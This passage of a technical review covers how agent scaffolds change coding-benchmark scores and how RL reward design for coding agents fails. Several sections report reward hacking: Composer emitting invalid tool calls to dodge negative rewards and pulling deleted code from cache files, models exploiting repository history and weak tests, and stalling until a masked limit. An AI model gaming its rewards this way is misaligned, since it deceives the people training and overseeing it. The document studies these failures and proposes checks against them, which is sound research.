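|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 89.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.6% |
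| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% | 51.3% |

Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 adds seven solved tasks in CORE-Agent, one in Claude Code and none in OpenCode. The CORE-Agent gain is probably real, because neither model used extended reasoning there and Opus 4.6 did better on all seven tasks where their results differed, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But someone who saw only the CORE-Agent result would expect far too much from the same upgrade in Claude Code.

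GPT-5.4 solved 17 fewer tasks in CORE-Agent than in Codex at the same reasoning setting. In CORE-Agent, it got 56% of its answers by looking at an image of a chart, compared with 1% in Codex. Across the study, reading answers from images worked well after the research code had run properly, but only about half the time after the agent had abandoned the code.

The other differences are harder to interpret because the reasoning settings varied. Opus 4.5 scored the same in OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but its outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that each scaffold makes different tasks solvable. However, Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning only in OpenCode, and some of the 12 outcomes may have differed only because results vary between runs.

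### Scaffolds evolved around a fixed model

Software can also search for a better scaffold while the model stays the same. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a simple coding agent and had it rewrite its own source code. The search keeps an archive of all versions. At each step, it either tests a version on another task or has a version edit itself after reading records of earlier attempts. An older method, HGM, shows the agent one failed attempt before each edit. The new method, MGM, can also show it two attempts by the same version at different tasks, or attempts by two versions at the same task.

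Each scaffold search used 200 task attempts and 24 edits. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, never changed, so any real gain came from the scaffold. Liu and colleagues tested whether the gain carries over to tasks not used in the search. Their scaffolds were evolved on about 60 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Tasks | Initial scaffold | After HGM | After MGM |
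|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot subset used in the search | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro subset, held out | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual subset, held out | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

HGM's gain of 27 points disappeared on the held-out tasks. MGM kept gains of 10 and 13 points, compared with 42 on Polyglot. These results show that a gain on the tasks used for development poorly predicts the gain elsewhere. They don't prove that the scaffold was overfitted to particular exercises, because the held-out tasks involve whole repositories.

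MGM's held-out gains are probably real but imprecisely measured. If each held-out subset had 60 tasks, as the percentages suggest, and 13% of outcomes flip between reruns, the standard error of each difference is about 4.7 points, and the gains are two to three times that. Liu and colleagues also ran few independent searches because of the cost, so another search might produce a scaffold that transfers better or worse.

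In a second experiment, they evolved a scaffold with Qwen on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and then put a different model in it.

| | Initial scaffold | Evolved scaffold (MGM) | Effect of the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% | +30.0 |

The scaffold helped DeepSeek three times as much as it helped the model that had developed it. Qwen's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 23 points to 3, so a comparison using only the initial scaffold would have made DeepSeek look much weaker than it can be. However, the experiment used the same 60 tasks as the search, so it tests whether the scaffold transfers to a new model but not to new tasks.

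Liu and colleagues also report that Qwen in an evolved scaffold scored higher than GPT-5 on Polyglot. GPT-5's score comes from a public leaderboard, so the two results differ in both model and scaffold. The comparison shows that a good scaffold can lift a small model past a larger model's published score, but we can't tell from it how GPT-5 would do in the evolved scaffold.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

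Automatic search can produce large gains from a weak starting point, but a more elaborate scaffold doesn't always beat a competent simple one. In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. Readers had suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds understated these horizons.

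METR mostly uses a plain ReAct loop and a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action. METR already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and it added results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

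To judge the differences, METR repeatedly resampled its data and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. METR concludes that the choice of scaffold does not make a huge difference for these two models.

METR read transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR regraded those runs. METR also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the preliminary estimate barely changed.

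The test still doesn't establish that the scaffolds are equally good. A result near 50% doesn't show how large a difference the test could have missed. METR also had preliminary signs that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so Claude Code and Codex were each compared with the METR scaffold that seemed to suit the model better. Both products are also designed for a user who checks in from time to time, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help even though there was no user.

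METR acknowledges that GPT-5-Codex, a coding-specialised version of GPT-5, might have made better use of the Codex scaffold. All of these models are from 2025, and METR expects to repeat the comparison as new ones appear.

### The strongest scaffold or a common one

METR had to answer the question because a safety evaluation that underestimates a model can do harm. A model that fails a dangerous task in a weak scaffold might succeed in a better one that other people build after its release. Evaluators call it under-elicitation when a test does not bring out everything a model can do. A safety evaluator therefore wants the highest score that a capable user could plausibly get, and should treat any lower score as a lower bound.

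Comparing models requires a common scaffold, even if neither model performs at its best in it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for assessing frontier capability. It also warns that adjusting the scaffold for each model can turn into tuning on the benchmark.

The two aims can lead to different scores for the same model. Inkling scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode, so an evaluator who tested it only in Pi would have underestimated it by at least that much. But an evaluator who compared Inkling's OpenCode score with GLM-5.3's mini-SWE-agent score would be comparing the scaffolds as well as the models.

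Using the same scaffold for every model still favours some models. Vals AI, which publishes independent model evaluations, gives every model a single Bash tool and finds that the models that do well tend to be proficient with Bash and other command-line tools, so its scores partly measure that skill. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark. A ranking from one scaffold is therefore best confirmed in a second.

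*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that under-elicitation did not matter less for better models, contrary to its advance prediction. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file reading rather than coding. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap between scaffolds, at 28 points.

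That figure leaves out attempts that a software fault interrupted. The gap was 14 points with those attempts counted as failures, and close to 14 when Starace used only the questions that every system completed at least once, so 14 points is the safer figure to quote. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

The interface used to call a model can also make the model look less capable than it is. MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service benchmark through the company's own interface than through the standard one most evaluators use. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface. A safety evaluator should therefore try the developer's recommended interface and settings before spending time on a better scaffold.

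How much effort counts as reasonable depends on who might use the model. The MGM search on SWE-bench Verified took about 96 hours on eight high-end GPUs, which a small company could afford. An evaluator who ignores such improvements assumes that nobody else will make them. Reporting the best of many noisy scores would inflate the result, so the evaluator can choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

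### How the Center for AI Safety checked its setup

A low score in a common scaffold may also come from a mistake in the evaluator's setup. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that CAIS's public dashboard runs every model in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. To check for setup mistakes before relying on those scores, CAIS also ran three GPT-5.4 models in Codex and tried to reproduce the scores OpenAI had reported.

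| Model (xhigh reasoning) | Terminus-2, run by CAIS | Codex, run by CAIS | Reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

When CAIS ran the models in Codex, its scores came within 0.3 to 3.7 points of OpenAI's. The tasks, machines and grader were therefore working roughly as they should, and most of the gap for the two smaller models came from the scaffold. On 731 tasks, the difference between reruns has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the shortfalls of 3.0 and 3.7 points are probably not just noise. One possible reason for them is that CAIS had blocked GitHub and hidden the repository history, two common sources of leaked solutions.

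CAIS reproduced scores in Codex, but its dashboard uses Terminus-2, so this check would not have detected a fault that affected only Terminus-2. The Claude results are some indirect evidence against such a fault. In Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, compared with the 51.6% Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with a reported 53.4%.

Running the models in a common scaffold, Terminus-2, also changes their ranking. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the companies' own numbers but trails it by 6.2 in Terminus-2. The gap between GPT models changes too, with GPT-5.4 ahead of its nano version by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than 3 in Codex. The dashboard fairly represents how models perform in Terminus-2, but it is a poor basis for choosing between the GPT models for use in Codex.

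CAIS found a larger gap for GPT-5, which scored about 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. METR found no advantage for Codex over Triframe with the same model. The two results are compatible because the studies compared Codex with different scaffolds and used different tasks.

### What a score report must disclose

Attribution often fails because the necessary details were never published. Of the 166 SWE-bench Verified runs that Bulut analysed, 34 didn't name their model. The scaffold names came in no standard form, and Bulut had to treat different versions of a scaffold as the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that a comparison of models is valid only if all of them ran in one disclosed scaffold, or if the evaluator varied the scaffold systematically and reported the effects. For others to check which change produced a gain, a report needs to include:

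- The exact model version and reasoning setting, and the provider and interface used to reach the model.
- The exact scaffold version, with any changes to its prompts, tools or context handling.
- The benchmark version and the list of tasks. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Epoch AI uses 484.
- The limits on time, steps, tokens and memory, and the rule for attempts that reached them.
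- The number of attempts per task, the rule for re-runs and the method of choosing a final answer.
- The agent's network access, and whether grading took place in a fresh container.
- The tasks that the developers used to tune the scaffold.
- The result for each task in each run, so that others can count flips.
- For any claimed improvement, the scores of the new model in the old scaffold and the old model in the new one.

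## Turning runs into training rewards

In reinforcement learning, the grader's verdicts are the training rewards, so a wrong verdict changes how the model behaves in later attempts, and those attempts produce the next rewards. The scaffold can contribute to wrong verdicts, for example by cutting an attempt short.

### Comparing attempts within a group

Most of the projects described here use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close relative. One update has four steps:

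1. The model attempts the same task several times, each time from the same starting point. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *VERLTOOL*, a framework for training agents that use tools, sampled eight attempts per coding task. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, which documents the full training of a coding agent, sampled four.
2. The grader gives each attempt a reward *R*, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
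3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each *R*. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size. Tool results also appear in the trajectory, but the model didn't write them, so the update skips them.

The group average adjusts for difficulty, so a pass counts for more on a task the model usually fails than on one it usually solves.

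Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. If the grader wrongly fails one of the correct attempts, the average drops to 0.125.

| Attempt | Advantage with correct grading | Advantage with one false failure |
|---|---|---|
| First correct attempt | +0.75 | +0.875 |
| Second correct attempt, wrongly failed | +0.75 | −0.125 |
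| Each of the six wrong attempts | −0.25 | −0.125 |

One wrong verdict has changed all eight advantages. The update discourages a correct fix, discourages the six wrong attempts half as much as it should, and gives the remaining pass extra credit. If the grader also fails the remaining pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, which would turn the correct values into +1.73 and −0.58, and the distorted ones into +2.65 and −0.38. Song and colleagues omit this division because it makes the size of an update depend on the task's difficulty. They also compare each attempt with the average of the others in its group, which in this example multiplies every advantage by 8/7.

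Groups with no passes are common on hard tasks, and *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists them among the main weaknesses of pass-or-fail rewards. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight runs contains both passes and failures about 34% of the time, and a group of four does so only about 19% of the time.

Random grading errors mostly slow training down. Suppose the grader fails correct attempts with probability *ε* and passes wrong ones with probability *δ*, regardless of what the model did. A correct attempt then receives, on average, 1 − *ε* − *δ* more reward than a wrong one. If rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, the average update is multiplied by the same factor but keeps its direction. Errors that depend on the model's behaviour do more harm, as when the model learns not to run the full test suite because doing so causes timeouts.

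### Rewards for unfinished attempts

An attempt can end before the model submits its work if the model reaches a turn, token or time limit, writes a broken tool call or loses its container. The developer's main options are then to give a reward of 0, grade the code as it stands, give part of the reward, or mask the attempt, which means leaving it out of the update.

Song and colleagues first gave a reward of 0 to every attempt that hit a limit. Early in training, about 20% of attempts did. The model often kept writing and revising its own tests without submitting anything. When the researchers later graded the code from these attempts, about 24.3% had solved the task, so about 5% of all attempts were correct fixes that received no reward. Given an average reward of about 0.35 at the start of training, that is roughly one correct fix in eight. Rewards fell and training eventually collapsed.

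Their final scheme submits the code automatically at the limit and grades it. With *r* for the test verdict, 1 or 0, the reward is

- *R* = *r* if the model submits its work
- *R* = 0.5 × *r* if it runs out of time, turns or tokens

If a container fails to start, they mask the attempt, because the model had nothing to do with it.

The half reward can encourage or discourage an attempt, depending on how the other attempts in its group score. Suppose that, in a group of four, one attempt submits a correct fix, one reaches a limit with a correct fix in place but not submitted, and two fail. The unsubmitted fix had an advantage of −0.33 under the old rule and has +0.17 under the new one, while the submitted fix now has +0.83. If the other three attempts had all submitted correct fixes, the unsubmitted one would get −0.5. The half reward therefore reinforces unsubmitted fixes on hard tasks, where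 most attempts fail, but discourages them on easy tasks, which teaches the model to submit.

Jiang and colleagues mask much more:

| Ending | SWE-Master | VerlTool |
|---|---|---|
| The model submits | Test verdict | Test verdict |
| Token limit | Half the test verdict | Reward of 0, masked |
| Time limit | Half the test verdict (limit of 90 minutes) | Reward of 0, masked (limit of 20 minutes) |
| Container fails to start | Masked | Masked, like other software exceptions |

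Masking attempts that ran out of time avoids punishing good work, but it also discards the correct fixes among them. Developers disagree about whether it helps. The developers of DeepSWE, an earlier coding agent, reported that masking cut-off attempts made training more stable. When Song and colleagues tried it, rewards declined steadily and training collapsed. They suggest the results differed because they had already trained their model on long example trajectories, while DeepSWE skipped that step and used easier tasks. Their own scheme grades unfinished work and halves its reward. They compared it with masking only as a whole, so the comparison doesn't show which of those two changes made the difference.

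The share of attempts that reach a limit probably matters too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many attempts were long for good reasons. Masking them removed most of the data and left too few attempts in each group to compare. The reward stopped rising, and the training software gave no warning of the cause. Raising the length limit solved the problem.

When a scaffold retries a whole task and the first patch fails but the second passes, giving both attempts a reward of 1 would reward the failed patch. *FC-SWE* (2026) scores each attempt separately, here 0 and 1, and keeps the failed attempt in the update so that the model can learn from the contrast.

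### When masking rewards opting out

Masking is risky when the model can trigger it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by emitting invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

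A short calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the algorithm compares every reward with a fixed baseline *b*, such as the average reward over all tasks. If the model solves a task with probability *p*, the average advantage of a real attempt is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)(0 − *b*) = *p* − *b*

If attempts with broken calls are masked, they contribute 0 to the update. A real attempt has an average advantage of *p* − *b*, where *p* is the model's solve rate on the task and *b* is the baseline, so a broken call scores better than a real attempt whenever *p* is below *b*. With a baseline of 0.4, for example, real attempts at a task that the model solves 10% of the time have an average advantage of −0.3, so each update makes them rarer and broken calls more common. Counting a broken call as a failure removes this incentive, because its advantage is then −*b*, which is never better than *p*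 − *b*.

The reward curve can look healthy while this happens. If the model solves half of its tasks 10% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, its average reward is 0.4. Once it opts out of all the hard tasks, the average over the remaining attempts is 0.7, although the model hasn't improved at any task. If the baseline follows that average upwards, opting out becomes advantageous on moderately difficult tasks as well.

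Comparing each attempt only with the unmasked attempts in its own group removes this incentive, at least to first order, because the advantages in the group add up to zero. In the group with two passes and six failures, the passes push towards attempting the task with a total weight of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, and the failures push away from it with a total weight of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Cursor doesn't say which baseline it used, but a user's request normally runs only once, so there may have been no group for comparison.

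The cancellation applies only if the model decides to opt out before its attempts start to differ. Suppose half of the attempts at a task run into trouble and then succeed 10% of the time, while the rest succeed 70% of the time. The group average is 0.4. Continuing after running into trouble has an average advantage of −0.3, while stalling until a masked limit carries no penalty. Masking attempts that hit time or token limits can therefore still encourage stalling, even when rewards are measured against a group average. This follows from the arithmetic and is not a reported fault of VerlTool.

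*ScienceIDE* (2026), which turns scientific software into training tasks, compromises by counting attempts that run out of budget in the group average but leaving their text out of the update. If two of eight attempts pass with a reward of 1, four fail with 0 and two run out of budget with 0, the average is 0.25. The advantages of the six finished attempts then add up to +0.5, so the update favours finishing overall. VerlTool's rule would have the same effect if its zeros count in the average. However, an attempt that is going badly still does better by running out of budget, which gives it an effective advantage of 0, than by submitting a wrong patch, which gives it an advantage of −0.25.

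The same problem can arise without masking. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but under this reward it never scored worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Developers should mask only failures that the model can't cause, such as a container failing to start. They usually shouldn't mask out-of-memory failures, because the agent's own commands may have used the memory.

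### Mistakes that the scaffold repairs

Many scaffolds respond to a broken tool call with a hint and let the model try again. This is useful in a product, but in training, if the run later passes, the broken call also receives positive reward.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Arctic-SWE* by training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on repeated passes through 160 tasks that it could already solve at least once in four tries. The model should eventually master such a small set if the training setup is sound. With an open-source setup that didn't penalise repaired calls, its score climbed to about 70%, then collapsed by the 11th pass.

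The researchers then gave zero reward to any attempt with an invalid or duplicate call, an exhausted budget or no explicit submission. This version reached 74.5% but began to collapse in the 42nd pass. The check ran after the parser, which had already repaired some malformed calls. Checking the raw text as well prevented the collapse, and the reward held at around 80%. After further fixes to the training software, it rose to 95.8%. In reruns, the version with the raw-text check stayed below 60%, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But both versions without that check collapsed again.

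A strict check works only if the parser is correct. The Kimi K2.6 errors described earlier came from a bug at the company serving the model, so penalising them would have trained the model to avoid valid calls.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more targeted remedy. One bad tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward, so the reward alone teaches the model little about it. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. The rest of the attempt keeps its ordinary reward.

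### Slow attempts in asynchronous training

Coding attempts can take anywhere from seconds to hours. In asynchronous training, the model keeps starting new attempts while the training software processes finished ones, so the hardware doesn't sit idle until the slowest attempt ends. However, fast attempts can gain too much influence on training.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to write programs for Kaggle machine-learning competitions. In one text-classification contest, the programs became much faster during training. The model settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored higher.

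The researchers explain this with a formula. If the model chooses an approach with probability *π* and the approach takes time Δ*t*, a training period of length *T* produces

number of samples ≈ *π* × *T* / Δ*t*

An approach that takes a tenth of the time would then have ten times the influence. The remedy is to multiply each update by the running time, which cancels Δ*t*. The model reportedly stopped favouring fast solutions after this change.

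The formula probably overstates the lasting bias because it treats *π* as the share of computing time that an approach receives. If each worker chooses again whenever it finishes, *π* is instead the share of choices, and over a long period with a fixed model, the number of samples is proportional to *π*. Multiplying by the running time would then favour slow approaches.

Even so, fast results arrive first. Suppose 100 workers repeatedly run programs that are equally likely to take one minute or ten. By the time the first slow result arrives, the trainer has received almost 100 fast ones, and its updates may already have made fast programs more likely. Time limits add to the bias by removing the slowest attempts.

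Coding agents face a related problem because the model changes while a long attempt is still running. Liu, Wang and colleagues drop attempts that are more than four updates old, and they train on a group only once all its attempts have finished. One slow attempt can therefore make the whole group unusable. At one point, their software sent 186 simultaneous requests to one processor and only 8 to others, so many attempts were slow for reasons unrelated to the task. Spreading the work more evenly reduced the number of dropped attempts from 27 to 0.8 per update and nearly halved the time per update.

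### How shortcuts become habits

In training, a leak or a weak test can teach the model a method that it then tries on other tasks. Suppose the model can't solve a task honestly but uses a shortcut in 2% of its attempts. About 15% of groups of eight attempts will include at least one that uses the shortcut. If exactly one does, that attempt gets an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125, so the update reinforces only the shortcut.

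Cursor saw this while training Composer 2.5. For some tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a working codebase and asked the model to rebuild it, with the project's tests as the reward. As the model improved, it found increasingly sophisticated workarounds. In one case, it recovered details of the deleted code from leftover cache files. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents.

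Blocking a shortcut during training may keep the model from becoming good at using it. Song and colleagues blocked two commands that display a repository's history during training. When they allowed the commands again in an evaluation, the trained model tried to use the history in 28 attempts, but it scored 58.4% overall, compared with 61.4% when the commands were blocked. The lower score may be due to chance, but access to the history gave this model no large advantage. Poolside's model, by contrast, trained with the history available and learned to exploit it.

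In some training collections, weak tests are more common than leaks. Liu, Wang and colleagues examined 17,861 tasks whose tests reject the original code and accept the reference solution. In 5,351 of them (30%), an AI reviewer could write a plausible but wrong patch that still earned full reward.

They then trained two copies of a model on the same 4,889 of these tasks, one copy with the original tests and the other with stricter tests.

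| | Original tests | Stricter tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks mastered by step 250 (all eight attempts in a group pass) | 40.9% | 29.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.5% at best through step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |

The model trained with better tests had lower training success but did better on new tasks. Some of the training success with the original tests must have come from wrong patches that passed. Since the tasks were identical, this is good evidence that better tests improve training, although most of the paper's comparisons use a single training run per condition.

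### Rewards finer than pass or fail

With pass-or-fail rewards, a nearly correct patch scores the same as an empty one. Partial credit can help, but the model may learn to collect it without doing the work. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang reward steps such as loading the data and training a model, which they detect from messages that the program prints. A separate, unchanging copy of the model inserts the print commands. If the model in training wrote them, it could earn the credit by printing the messages and skipping the steps.

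A second option is a learned judge, a model that reads an attempt and estimates the probability that it is correct. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, found that judges that are similarly good at choosing the best of several patches, a common way to assess them, can differ greatly as training rewards. Two of their judges improved patch selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. As training rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training unstable until it collapsed.

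Selection depends only on which patch gets the highest score, whereas training uses all the scores. In a hypothetical group of eight attempts, two of them correct, a good judge might give the correct attempts 0.9 each and the others 0.1. The average is 0.3, so the advantages are +0.6 and −0.2. A worse judge might give the correct attempts 0.9 and 0.3 and all the others 0.6. Both judges would select a correct patch. But the worse judge's average is 0.6, so the second correct attempt has an advantage of −0.3, and the six wrong ones have 0, so the update doesn't penalize them.

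Shum and colleagues use two further measures to detect this. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Calibration measures how closely the scores match actual success rates. If a judge is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct. The judge that worked well for training had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other's and was about three times better calibrated. With only two judges, the experiment can't show which property mattered more.

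For their final training runs, they added the judge's score, between 0 and 1, to a base reward of 1 for a solved task, 0 for an unsolved one and −0.5 for an unfinished attempt. A solved task earns at least 1 and an unsolved one at most 1, so the judge can distinguish between two failures but can't rank a failure above a pass. This is consistent with *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers that recommends basing rewards for bug fixing on tests and using other signals only as a supplement.

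| Reward | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Judge only | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated judge only | 21.0% | 15.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, training with the combined reward led to a score of 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. A gain of this size could be noise on any one benchmark, but the combined reward also led on the other four benchmarks tested. It includes the penalty for unfinished attempts, so the judge may not account for the whole gain. The damage from the poorly calibrated judge is much too large to be noise.

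The whole trajectory must also fit in the judge's context window. With a 32,000-token window, the judge could score only 12.5% of the attempts, compared with 99.5% at 128,000 tokens. If a developer masks the attempts that don't fit, very long attempts become another way to avoid a low reward.

### Checks during training

Before a long run, a developer can test the setup on a small set of solvable tasks, as Liu, Wang and colleagues did, and continue well past the first gains, since both of the public setups they tried looked successful early on. During the run, these checks can catch most of the problems described above:

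- Count how attempts end, separately for easy and hard tasks. If broken calls or masked endings become more common on the hard ones, the model may be opting out. Plot the average reward a second time with every masked attempt counted as 0, because opting out can't raise that version.
- Grade a sample of cut-off attempts even if the results don't enter the update. If many are correct, raise the limit or reward unsubmitted work.
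- Track how many groups still contain both passes and failures after masking. A fall in this number can explain a flat reward curve.
- Compare the running times of the attempts that enter the update with those of the attempts that time out or become too old.
- Validate the model's raw tool calls before any software repairs them.
- Read a sample of passing attempts, especially on tasks that the model has only just begun to solve, and look for shortcuts. Track simple behaviour as well, such as how often the model edits files or runs tests.
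- If a learned judge provides part of the reward, run the tests on some of its high-scoring and low-scoring attempts at regular intervals. Its calibration may worsen as the model's behaviour changes.

The developer also needs regular scores on tasks outside the training set. In the main Arctic-SWE run, the 4B model's score on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 64.2% at step 250 and then fell by 8.6 points over the next 200 steps, a relative drop of 13.4%. The training reward fell by only 3.4%. The software had been retiring tasks once the model mastered them and counting them as solved from then on. On a retested sample of retired tasks, the model's success rate fell from about 95% at step 350 to 85% at step 500. A 9B model trained with the same tasks and settings showed no significant drop, so retiring tasks doesn't always cause forgetting. Retesting a few retired tasks is an easy way to check.

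## Testing a trained model in other scaffolds

Developers usually train and test a coding agent in the same scaffold. If its pass rate there rises by 20 points, the model may have become better at fixing bugs, or just better at working in that scaffold. Better bug fixing also helps someone who runs the model in a different scaffold, but skill at working in the original one may help them little.

A model trained in one scaffold can learn its exact tool-call format, its turn structure, such as whether every reply must contain a call, and planning habits, such as how long to explore the code before the first edit. If a model trained with an editing tool is then run in mini-SWE-agent, it might still find the faulty loop in `parse_duration` but try to fix it by calling an editing tool that mini-SWE-agent doesn't provide.

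An evaluator can estimate how much of a gain carries over to other scaffolds by running the trained model and its base model (the model before this training) in a scaffold that the training didn't use.

### What a model learns besides fixing bugs

In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on records of stronger models' successful attempts in OpenHands. None of the tasks involved fixing a bug in a repository, and most only required the agent to find the right piece of code and write a comment there. The model's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified still rose from 7.0% to 32.4%, about as high as after training on a dataset that included bug fixes. The share of attempts in which the model never repeated an action three times in a row rose from 71% to 98%. Much of what the base model lacked was apparently the ability to search, edit files and keep going.

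Two smaller experiments in the same study changed the format of the training records but hardly changed their content. In one, the model learned to put its plan for a fix in a final message instead of a file, and its score on 50 easier SWE-bench tasks collapsed. The other used records from o3-mini, which often reasons in one turn and calls a tool in the next. The model trained on these records produced turns that contained only reasoning and never learned to call tools. Putting each piece of reasoning in the same turn as the tool call that followed it solved the problem.

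Training on bug fixes can also fail to improve other coding skills. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven public models whose training had raised their SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points. Each model did four kinds of task without an agent loop, such as completing a single method in Django, the project that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In 18 of the 28 comparisons, the trained model did worse than its base model. Many of the differences are small enough to be noise, but some are not. SWE-agent-LM-7B wrote a correct method body in 5.9% of cases, compared with 52.9% for its base model, and it sometimes failed to follow the instructions. The study changed the tasks and removed the scaffold, so it doesn't measure transfer between scaffolds.

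### Four trained models in four scaffolds

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) measured that transfer directly. They built software that translates messages between a scaffold and a model, so an unmodified scaffold such as Claude Code can run with a model it doesn't normally support. They then compared four fine-tuned models and two base models on SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 100 turns. The table shows pass rates, with each trained model's gain over its base model in brackets.

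| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 18.4% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% (+23.6) | 44.2% (+21.0) | 37.6% (+29.6) | 8.4% (−10.0) |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% (+25.2) | 33.4% (+10.2) | 26.4% (+18.4) | 35.8% (+17.4) |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% (+21.5) | 50.8% (+27.6) | 15.6% (+7.6) | 26.2% (+7.8) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 (base) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 14.0% | 27.6% |
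| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% (+24.5) | 46.0% (+19.2) | 20.4% (+6.4) | 35.8% (+8.2) |

The SWE-Lego and Nebius models trained on attempts in OpenHands, SERA came from a different pipeline, and Nex-N1 trained on a mix of formats.

Training helped in 15 of the 16 cases, but often by much less outside OpenHands. The Nebius model kept about three quarters of its OpenHands gain in Claude Code, a third in OpenCode and a quarter in mini-SWE-agent. If only one of the trained and base models solves the task in a quarter of the 500 tasks, each gain has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so noise can't explain the drop from 24.5 points in OpenHands to 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent.

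SWE-Lego did worse than its base model in OpenCode because OpenCode's parser couldn't read the tool calls SWE-Lego had learned to write. Most of its attempts there contained no usable action. In mini-SWE-agent, which has no tool-calling interface, it improved on the base model by more than it did in OpenHands. An evaluator who had tried only OpenCode might have concluded that SWE-Lego's training didn't help in other scaffolds.

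SWE-Lego's gain of 29.6 points in mini-SWE-agent may overstate how much better it became at fixing bugs. Its base model solved only 8% of the tasks in that scaffold, perhaps because it had trouble using the scaffold. General practice as an agent could have fixed that problem.

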